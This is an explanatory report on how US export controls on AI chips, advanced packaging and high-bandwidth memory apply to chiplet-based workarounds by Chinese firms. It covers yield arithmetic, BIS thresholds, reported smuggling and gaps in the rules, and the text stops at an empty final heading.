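# US export controls on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as a check on chiplet workarounds

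## What could chiplets and packaging do for a country cut off from advanced chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has revised the restrictions several times, with major rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. Much of this revision stems from the fact that a manufacturer can assemble a powerful processor from several smaller pieces of silicon and set fast memory beside them. Each piece may be weaker, older or less suspicious-looking than the finished product.

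Firms might group several chips from older production lines to get closer to the performance of the newest ones, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists among the possible gaps in the controls. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch go further in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, treating packaging as a key example of Chinese firms "designing around" American technology, a practice they think the controls have sped up. Two chip equipment makers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for that study, and equipment makers stand to lose sales under tight controls. How much performance firms can gain by grouping older chips depends on how factories make processors.

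### Dies, packages and memory

Production starts at a foundry, a company that makes silicon to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is the leading one in China. The foundry takes a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, and builds many copies of the same circuit on it. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A process is the foundry's method for making transistors of a given size. The industry labels processes in nanometres. A 5 nm process is newer than a 14 nm one and fits more transistors into the same area.

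A bare die is fragile, so it goes into a package that protects it, helps carry off heat and connects it to a circuit board. This work is often done by an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company, or OSAT, which cuts up the wafer, packages the dies and tests them, as Wevolver's *OSAT Semiconductor Services* (2025) describes. TechNode's *Exploring China's evolving role in advanced packaging* (2024) notes that foundries such as TSMC have been moving into packaging themselves. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, firms regarded packaging as labour-intensive, low-value work and moved it overseas, mostly to Asia, before they came to see how much of a processor's performance depends on it.

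Advanced packaging changed this by joining several dies so closely that data passes between them at very high speed. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies inside one package as if they were one chip. The dies can sit side by side on an ordinary package base, which is cheap. For faster links, they sit on an interposer, a slab (often of silicon) with very fine wiring. TSMC sells its version as CoWoS. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the interposer as a relatively outdated chip that connects the others.

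AI processors need the fast links mainly for memory. If memory delivers data too slowly, the processor sits idle. This problem is central to the account in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses it by stacking memory dies vertically, right beside the processor. As *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains, each stack has eight or twelve memory dies on top of a base die. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical metal connections through the dies, carry power and signals up and down the stack. More than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires that dense, so HBM needs advanced packaging.

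HBM is hard to make. The TSVs take up room that would otherwise store data, and each layer is another chance to spoil the stack. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each bond in an eight-layer stack succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks survive, and they warn that real losses grow faster than this as stacks get taller. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, projected that SK Hynix of South Korea would ship 59% of the year's HBM, with Samsung, also South Korean, and Micron of the United States at about 20% each.

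Making an AI processor usually takes more than one company. A foundry makes the processor dies, a memory maker supplies complete HBM stacks, and an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) or the foundry's own packaging line puts them together.

### Why splitting helps a maker with a poor process

Every process leaves defects scattered over the wafer, and one in the wrong place can kill a die. The share of dies that work is the yield. In the simplest model defects land at random, and the yield is the chance that a die catches none of them:

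Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Take D as 0.2 per square centimetre. That is a middling-to-poor figure: Feng and Ma use 0.13 for TSMC's 7 nm process when it was new. A die of 8 cm², about the size of a large AI processor, catches 1.6 defects on average, and about 20% of such dies work. Cut the design into two dies of 4 cm² and about 45% of them work.

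The gain comes from testing the half-size dies before joining them. Without testing, splitting would achieve nothing, because the chance that both halves work is 45% of 45%, or about 20%, the same as for the undivided die. With testing, the maker discards bad halves and joins only good ones, whereas a defect in the undivided die wastes all 8 cm². Each working processor therefore uses about 18 cm² of wafer instead of about 40, and the same wafer yields 2.2 times as many processors.

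The worse the process, the bigger the effect:

| Defects per cm² | Working dies at 8 cm² | Working dies at 4 cm² | Processors per wafer after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 67% | 1.5 times as many |
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 2.2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 7.4 times as many |

This is why chiplets matter more to a foundry without the best equipment than to TSMC. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a large die is nearly impossible to make, but two dies half its size can still be made at high cost.

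The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of chiplets. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several while neighbouring dies have none. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers the negative binomial formula for this reason, as do Feng and Ma: Y = (1 + AD/c)^(−c), where a smaller c means more clustering. With c set to 3 for illustration, the yields at 0.2 defects become 28% and 49%, and splitting gives about 1.8 times as many processors instead of 2.2. Makers can also salvage some flawed large dies by switching off the damaged part, which neither formula accounts for.

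Splitting a chip into more chiplets brings diminishing returns. Feng and Ma found that for an 800 mm² design at 5 nm, going from three chiplets to five cut the cost of defects by less than a further 10%, while overheads rose.

Die size is also limited, because the machines that print circuits cannot expose much more than about 8.6 cm² at once. The largest AI processors are already near that limit, and a processor with more silicon has to be made by joining dies, however advanced the manufacturing process.

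### What joining dies does not fix

Joining dies adds area but does not increase transistor density. Nvidia's H100, an American AI processor under export restrictions since 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single die of over 800 mm², according to the market research firm Yole Group. That is roughly 100 million per square millimetre. A foundry that manages half that density needs about 16 cm² of working silicon to match it. If it makes four dies of 4 cm² each, at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each processor uses about 36 cm² of wafer. An undivided die at full density uses about 40 cm² at the same defect rate, so the yield gained by splitting only slightly more than offsets the area added by the larger transistors.

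Combining chiplets also doesn't restore the energy efficiency of advanced chips. Older transistors generally use more energy for each operation, and moving data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one. A data centre of such processors therefore needs more electricity and cooling for the same work. A country with plenty of power can accept this, since wafers from its best production lines are probably harder to obtain than electricity.

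Splitting a processor into chiplets also takes extra silicon and adds packaging losses. Each chiplet needs circuitry to exchange data with its neighbours, and Feng and Ma allow 10% of the area for it. In the two-die example, that increases each die to about 4.4 cm² and the wafer area per processor from 18 to about 21 cm². Packaging losses compound with each component placed. Suppose a package holds two processor dies and six HBM stacks. If each of the eight placements succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of packages work. At 95%, only 66% do. Each failure can waste good dies and good memory. The memory alone is a serious loss, since HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate cited by CSIS.

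Feng and Ma calculate that defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² die at 5 nm, so splitting it into chiplets saves money. At 14 nm, a mature process with fewer defects, better yield saves up to 35%, but the cost of packaging and links cancels most or all of that saving. They conclude that advanced packaging is worth its cost only with advanced processes. This conclusion applies poorly to a country under export controls, because their model leaves out performance and power and compares chiplets with a large die that the same firm could make instead. A Chinese firm that cannot buy an H100 would otherwise have no such processor, so it may accept costs that an ordinary commercial firm would not.

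A country cut off from advanced chips cannot obtain HBM by paying more for packaging. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as late as November 2026, although Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors, was shipping its own HBM without a named source.

### Three ways round a limit on advanced chips

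The simplest workaround is to buy many small chips that the rules permit and make them work together. AI computation divides fairly well among processors, so a buyer can use several weak chips in place of a strong one and accept slower links between them. If the seller supplies chiplets instead of finished chips, the buyer can join them inside one package and lose much less performance. The effect of any limit on performance per chip therefore depends on how the rules define one chip.

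A country can also make processors at home, from local dies and imported HBM. China is well placed to do this because it already has large packaging companies. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, describes the effort spreading from the biggest OSATs to specialist packaging houses and chiplet start-ups. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that the country's largest equipment makers are investing in this technique, which joins dies directly, without the usual solder bumps. This is evidence of investment more than of output. But China already has some of the know-how. Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packager, has held a permanent licence to technology from the American chip designer AMD since 2016, and Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that controls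 introduced nine years later cannot take it back. The weak points of this route are the local foundry's process and the reliance on foreign memory.

The remaining possibility is to order modest-looking dies from a foreign foundry such as TSMC and package them somewhere else. The customer gets the density and energy efficiency of TSMC's transistors, which joining less advanced dies together can't match. This works because the foundry sees the die and the name on the order, which may be a front company's, but not what the die will be packaged with. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used design firms as go-betweens to have TSMC make its Ascend chips.

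### The legal tools

The BIS control list describes goods, software and technology by their technical features and numbers each entry. The entry for advanced computing chips and HBM is 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

China belongs to Country Group D:5, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* labels "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries". For these purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Under the rules, moving the purchase abroad does not help much, because the chip controls also cover foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS reviews license applications for the most sensitive items under a presumption of denial, but the government can still approve sales, as it did in August 2025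 when it allowed two AI processors, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, to be sold to China.

Most of the dies and HBM in question come from Taiwan and South Korea, where US export law would not normally apply, but the foreign direct product rule extends it. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad can fall under US controls if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced factory runs on some American machines, so the rule reaches very far. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and CSIS explains that it covers Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM on the same grounds. Whether the sale of a covered item needs a licence still depends on the item, the destination and the buyer, which the exporter has to check.

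The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence even where the same goods could go freely to someone else. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated 2025) give the usual review policy for these licences as a presumption of denial. The list's weakness is that a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically covered, though it breaks the rules if it acts as a front. BIS published a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to affiliates, then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through 10 January 2027.

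These controls give BIS little power over factories in China. CSIS says the United States does not expect Chinese firms at home to comply, and that the pressure falls on American and allied companies, which have a great deal to lose. The controls can therefore interrupt a workaround only where it depends on one of those companies to sell the small chips, make the HBM or factory tools, or take the order as a foreign foundry. Once a Chinese packager has the dies and memory, it no longer needs a supplier that could refuse to sell to it.

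## How did the 2022 and 2023 rules count chips that are split up and joined together?

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first version of the control, set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China under 3A090 only if it met both.

One condition was a computing power score of at least 4,800, which the seller calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, counting both directions but excluding traffic with working memory such as HBM.

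The link condition made some sense, because training a large AI model spreads the work over many processors that constantly exchange results, but designers could easily avoid it by slowing the links. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which comes to 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 GB/s and sold the chip in China as the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, lists link speed as the only difference between the two. The 2022 rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

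Chinese buyers therefore lost a third of the link speed and none of the computing power.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later BIS had learned that chips outside its limits could be nearly as good for training AI models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090 without the link condition. In a reply to commenters in the same document, BIS says that it "retains" the transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 has no such test. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* (2023) also describes it as removed.

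The rewritten entry uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old computing figure:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. AI computation consists mostly of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations in their datasheets, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. The seller has to use the theoretical peak and whichever bit length gives the highest result. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data doesn't count, so the A100's TPP is still 4,992 even though Nvidia advertises twice the speed with that feature on.

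The new measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The A100's die measures about 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. CSET calls density a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because better designs and newer processes fit more computing into the same area.

The 2023 rule combined the two measures in four paragraphs:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
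|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS, 25-day review |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notice to BIS, 25-day review |

3A090 does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Such chips at or above 4,800 need only the notice, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip did under the 2023 rule.

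On a press call before the rule came out, an unnamed official said the density test was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string chips together to get similar performance. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* reports the remark, and also that officials credited the test with covering the A800 and its successor, the H800. That isn't quite right for the A800, because its TPP of 4,992 is over the 4,800 threshold, which applies at any density, so dropping the link condition was enough to cover it.

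Suppose a designer cuts the A100 into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,664 on about 275 mm², but its density is still 6.04, because the cut divides computing power and area by the same factor. Under the 4,800 TPP limit alone, all three could go to China freely, but paragraph a.2 catches each of them because of its density.

If an A100 were cut into four, each piece would have a TPP of 1,248 and the same density of 6.04. No paragraph applies below a TPP of 1,600, so the density test covers an A100 cut into thirds but not one cut into quarters.

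### Adding up dies, packages and boards

If the seller puts the four quarter-size dies into one package before export, the formula adds up their processing units. The package has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 mm² and needs a licence, just like the A100. A firm can split a design to improve its yield, but this doesn't help it avoid the rule if it sells the dies joined together.

CSET says sellers should calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, so four separately packaged chips on one board also count as 4,992. It bases this on the regulations' broad definition of an integrated circuit, and says this has been the case since October 2022. But in the 2023 rule, BIS told a commenter that 3A090 is based on the performance of "a single chip", which makes the treatment of boards less certain than that of packages.

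The definition of area also stops designers from lowering the density by padding the package with cheap silicon. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Foundries switched to these at roughly 16 or 14 nm, so dies from older production lines don't count. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 mm² has a density of 6.7. If a 400 mm² die from an older line counted, adding it would lower the density to 2.9 and free the package from controls. Because it doesn't count, the density stays at 6.7. HBM stacks don't count either, as a Commerce Department official confirmed in a briefing that CSET cites.

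Padding with modern silicon does work, and Nvidia's next chip for China relied on much the same effect. The H20 uses the large die of the H100, about 814 mm², with most of its computing power disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It is just below the TPP threshold of 2,400 in b.1 and below the density threshold of 3.2 in b.2, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence or a notice. As a result, much of its expensive silicon does little. By comparison, the H200, a later Nvidia chip with the same type of die, has a TPP of 15,832.

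Nvidia gave the H20 about 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly twice the A800's. The 2023 rules set no threshold for memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing power for running a trained AI model.

### What the floor leaves free

Ten chips with a TPP just under 1,600 add up to about as much computing power as one H200. A foundry could make them on its newest process, at any density, and with links of any speed, since 3A090 no longer limits link speed. A Chinese packager could then join them without the extra area and electricity that older dies need. The packager would still need HBM, which BIS did not restrict as a separate product until December 2024.

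BIS seems to have left this gap to avoid restricting gaming chips and discontinued data-centre models. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips, but a plain limit of 1,600 would also have covered those products. The density test and the data-centre criterion exclude them, but also leave a buyer free to collect gaming chips with a TPP of up to 4,800, at any density. The remaining obstacle is that such chips usually lack the fast connections that data centres need.

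The 2022 rule does have one provision that counts computing power across a whole building. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a supercomputer in China, which the rule defines as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At the standard 32-bit speed that Lenovo's guide gives for the A800, reaching 200 petaflops would take over 10,000 of those chips. The provision guards against very large purchases by buyers whose plans the seller knows. A firm can avoid it by spreading its small chips over several sites or by not saying what they are for.

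Commercial risk probably deters sellers more. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said on the 2023 press call that the administration would update the rules at least once a year. A company that designs a chiplet to fall just under the threshold may lose its only market before recovering the design cost.

### Chips that China assembles itself

These calculations apply to a product when someone exports or transfers it. CSET points out that a die can have a lower TPP when it leaves the foundry than the finished package does, since the package may contain several dies. If a foreign packager joins two dies with a TPP of 2,500 each and ships the result to China, it is exporting a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and needs a licence. If SMIC makes the same two dies and a Chinese packager joins them, the package is just as powerful but has no foreign seller, and a lower threshold or a better density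 formula would not change that.

BIS could instead have restricted what foreign firms supply to Chinese packagers, but in 2023 it mostly declined to. The rules already restricted supplies to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS excluded "back-end" steps, such as assembly, testing and packaging, provided they do not alter the technology level of a chip. If technology level means the generation of the transistors, joining four dies doesn't alter it, even though the package has four times the TPP of each die.

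For dies that Chinese firms order abroad, the 2023 rule relied on the foundry to anticipate what the finished product would contain. The rule added a red flag for designs that will include HBM and more than 50 billion transistors once finished.

### Finished chips since 2025

The H20 needed no licence for about a year and a half. In April 2025 the government notified Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The notice left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, but it brought back the link speed criterion, which BIS had dropped in 2023, and added memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had ignored. That summer, the government reversed course and agreed to grant licences for the H20.

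In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes it as six times as powerful as the H20 and puts the decision down to Nvidia's lobbying. BIS (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s can now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. DRAM is the type of memory that HBM stacks contain, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains the figure as the combined bandwidth between the chip and all of its DRAM. The two chips that BIS names as examples both fit, according to figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a data-centre contractor's blog:

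| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 that triggers the licence requirement, so sellers still have to apply. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits for the easier review, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial continues for 3A090 chips in most circumstances. The easier review also covers only exports from the United States, so it excludes chips shipped directly to China from a factory in Taiwan.

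Joined chips count together here too. Two H200 processors in one package, each with its own memory, would have a TPP of 31,664 and 9,600 GB/s of bandwidth, exceeding both limits, though each would qualify if sold separately. But BIS no longer relies only on per-chip limits. Applicants must keep their shipments to China within a cap tied to US volumes, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, so a buyer can't make up for the limits simply by ordering more. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) adds that a chip qualifies only if it was already on commercial sale in the United States on 13 January 2026. Nvidia could not have used this rule for the A800 or the H20, each of which it designed for China to fit a published limit.

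The House Select Committee on China (2026) objected to the H200 decision because of the chip's memory. The H200 uses HBM3E, a recent and scarce generation of HBM that Nvidia's Blackwell chips also need, and the committee cited reports that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s. It argued that American customers could have used every stack that goes to China. Those orders may not have turned into sales. According to an undated headline on the page of Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, Nvidia expects zero revenue from China even with the H200 approved.

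## What do the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory cover, and what do they miss?

China can get some HBM inside permitted Nvidia chips, but a company that designs its own AI processors has to buy the memory separately. Chinese companies could mostly do so until December 2024. According to CSIS, Huawei bought from the same three makers as Nvidia, mainly from Samsung.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended those open sales. BIS said that China's home-grown AI chips "rely upon imported HBM", so restricting HBM would slow China's efforts to make them. The accompanying press release, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), adds the military aim of slowing China's development of AI that could change the future of warfare.

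### The limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

The new paragraph, 3A090.c, identifies HBM by its speed for its size:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

Exporting HBM to China requires a licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. The control applies whether or not the memory follows industry standards, so a maker can't avoid it just by using its own design.

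HBM2, which dates from 2016, has 1,024 data wires that each carry 2 gigabits per second, for a total of 256 GB/s (1,024 × 2 ÷ 8, since a byte is 8 bits). HBM3 has the same number of wires, but each carries 6.4 gigabits per second.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate stack area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |

Stack sizes vary a little between makers, but not enough to exempt HBM3 from the controls. An HBM3 stack would have to cover more than 400 mm² to bring its memory bandwidth density down to the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm².

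BIS chose to limit bandwidth density rather than bandwidth per stack so that the control would still apply to a chip that uses more, smaller stacks. Under a limit of 500 GB/s per stack, a memory maker could replace each HBM3 stack with two half-size stacks of about 410 GB/s each, and a chip designer could fit twice as many into the same space. The density test would still cover those smaller stacks, because half the bandwidth on half the area is still 7.4 GB/s per mm². The H20's 4,000 GB/s needs about 540 mm² of HBM3, but it would need at least 2,000 mm² of memory below the control's threshold of 2 GB/s per mm², which is about two and a half times the area of the H20's processor die.

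A seller can lower a stack's score under this formula by putting it in an oversized package. When a stack is inside a package, the formula divides bandwidth by the area of the whole package. BIS did not exclude empty space from that area, although it excluded older silicon from the area used to calculate performance density. BIS could still treat a package enlarged only for this purpose as evasion.

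As with processors, BIS reviews applications from Chinese-headquartered companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, under a presumption of denial. Applications from a foreign company's plant in China get a presumption of approval.

### The exception for older memory

The control begins at a density of 2, but a seller can ship memory between 2 and 3.3 without a licence on certain conditions. Some summaries, including the one from CSIS, mistake the 3.3 ceiling for this exception for the point at which the control begins. Standard HBM2, at 2.8, qualifies for the exception, but a faster version that runs at 2.4 gigabits per second per wire is just above 3.3 and doesn't. Officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through under strict checks.

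BIS limits the exception to sellers headquartered in the United States or a close ally. The buyer has to be the company that designed the finished chip. The seller has to ship the memory straight to the packaging site, which can't be a Chinese plant that also makes advanced chips. The finished chip must stay below the processor thresholds in 3A090, unless a temporary licence covers its production.

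If an American or allied company owns the packaging site, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packager, including Chinese ones, must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them before passing them on. If the count is off by more than 1%, the seller must stop dealing with that designer and packager until it has an explanation. If it can't find one, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of noticing it.

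The 1% limit is tight. If a seller ships 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 9,850, it has to explain the missing 150. Even a careful packager can lose 8% of its packages, so ordinary scrap would exceed the limit unless the packager returned its failed packages too. An honest packager can do that, but one that wanted to divert memory would have to produce enough convincing broken chips to account for the missing stacks.

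BIS's conditions for the exception are looser than CSIS's description, which says the exception rules out AI use altogether. The conditions refer to the thresholds in 3A090, and an AI chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below all of them. Such a chip would still be limited to old memory, and it would need 16 stacks of HBM2 to match the H20's bandwidth.

### Memory already attached to a processor

3A090.c does not cover a package that contains both HBM and a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. BIS reasoned that its concern was HBM sold on its own, and that existing processor controls were sufficient for everything else. Without such an exclusion, a seller would need a memory licence for every chip containing HBM, including chips that BIS had decided to allow.

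But since the processor thresholds ignore memory, a feeble processor with several stacks of the latest HBM passes them easily.

Smugglers send HBM to China attached to processors that no data centre would want, and buyers then keep the memory and throw the processor away, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Stan (2026), summarising the report in *HBM smuggling*, says that many stacks don't survive the process. Samsung and SK Hynix, whose memory was involved, both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

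The method is plausible because it closely fits the text of the rule, but how much HBM arrives this way is unknown. The Information's own report called the extent unclear, and TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* criticised it for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names.

Packages that combine high-bandwidth memory with a weak processor may be illegal even on paper. If buyers want only the memory, then memory is arguably the package's dominant function, and 3A090.c applies. But a freight company or customs officer sees a low-end processor with a classification that looks correct. A limit on a package's total memory bandwidth would be easier to check than its dominant function. BIS has already used such limits for the H20 and the H200, though not for packages with weak processors in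 general.

### The tools for making HBM

Blocking imports would achieve little if Chinese firms could buy the equipment to make HBM themselves. The most specialised step is making the TSVs, the vertical connections through each die, which starts with etching deep, narrow holes into the silicon. BIS requires a licence for etching tools designed for this job if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute, with less than 2% variation. Such a tool could cut a hole 50 micrometres deep and 5 wide in about seven minutes. The speed and uniformity criteria limit the control to machines fit for mass production, and BIS believes the depth criterion excludes the TSVs in older products.

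The holes initially stop partway through the wafer. After filling them with metal, the manufacturer grinds down the back of the wafer and etches away the remaining silicon covering the metal. BIS also controls the tools for this "reveal etch" if they can detect when to stop and can correct for uneven grinding. Silicon interposers also contain TSVs, so both entries affect the packaging of processors as well as memory.

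A separate entry covers software for designing packages with several dies or chiplets, if it handles complex three-dimensional layouts and simulates signal loss and interference between the parts. BIS also controls software keys in the same way as the programs they unlock, so a Chinese firm can't simply renew an expiring subscription to a controlled program. The key controls don't affect copies that need no renewal.

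To build a stack, a manufacturer must also thin the dies, align them and bond them together. None of the tool entries that BIS added or revised in December 2024 describes a bonder or a wafer grinder. The rule therefore created no China-wide licence requirement for either, and suppliers could keep selling them to ordinary Chinese packaging firms. A supplier may still need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or the machine is going to a plant that makes advanced chips. The omission matters because much of the difficulty of making tall stacks lies in bonding.

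### When a memory factory counts as advanced

The broader control on production restricts sales to advanced Chinese plants. CSIS calls these restrictions the strictest in the 2022 package because they bar American firms from knowingly selling almost anything to those plants. The control's reach therefore depends heavily on which plants count as advanced.

The original test for DRAM was a half-pitch (roughly half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array) of 18 nm or less. BIS concluded that factories could get round this test by redesigning the memory cells or stacking the dies, and that it did not capture HBM. In December 2024 BIS replaced it with two alternatives, a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 BIS tightened these thresholds to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added a third alternative, more than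 3,000 TSVs in a die.

A 16-gigabit memory die measuring 110 mm² has a density of about 0.15 gigabits per mm², which is below either limit. A stack of eight has a density of about 1.2, because the capacity grows eightfold while the footprint stays the same. The density test therefore catches HBM made from ordinary memory, but only once someone has stacked it. Under this test alone, a factory could make the dies, leave the stacking to another company and stay below the limit. The TSV count closes off this option, since it applies to a single die and ordinary DRAM has few TSVs or none.

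The rules are less clear for a company that only does the stacking. BIS's 2023 exemption for packaging may cover it, since stacking doesn't change the transistors, but stacking takes the memory over a limit that BIS now uses to define an advanced chip.

Tools from allied countries are another gap. The new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment exempts shipments from 33 countries, among them Japan and most of the European Union. BIS says it exempted them because their governments can control the tools themselves. CSIS reports that officials also saw the exemption as an incentive for South Korea, which is not on the list, to adopt matching controls.

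### Stockpiles and prices

The control came more than two years after the first restrictions on AI processors, and CSIS says Chinese firms acquired "massive volumes" of HBM in the meantime. BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Cargo already in transit on 6 January could still be delivered until 3 February. BIS said it staggered the dates to give companies time to adapt, but this also gave Chinese buyers one final month to buy HBM legally.

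HBM can be stored for long periods, so a stockpile can postpone the effect of a ban by a year or more. A Shenzhen broker told The Information, in remarks that Stan quotes, that a unit of HBM3E sold in China for about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, when the control had already been in force for most of a year. If the broker is right, supply tightened in the second year, as it would if stockpiles were running down.

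This is one dealer's account of an illegal market, and the control isn't the only possible cause of the high price. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) describes a general memory shortage in China. Even so, a price several times higher suggests that smuggling has not come close to replacing open sales.

Reports about Huawei's HBM supply seem to conflict. Downing says, without naming a source, that Huawei is shipping its own HBM. The Information says Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei has reportedly asked some of them to find the memory themselves, which suggests that its supply isn't secure. The two accounts could both be true if Huawei's own HBM is too scarce for the flagship. Huawei's name on a stack also doesn't show who made the dies inside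 it.

### China's own HBM

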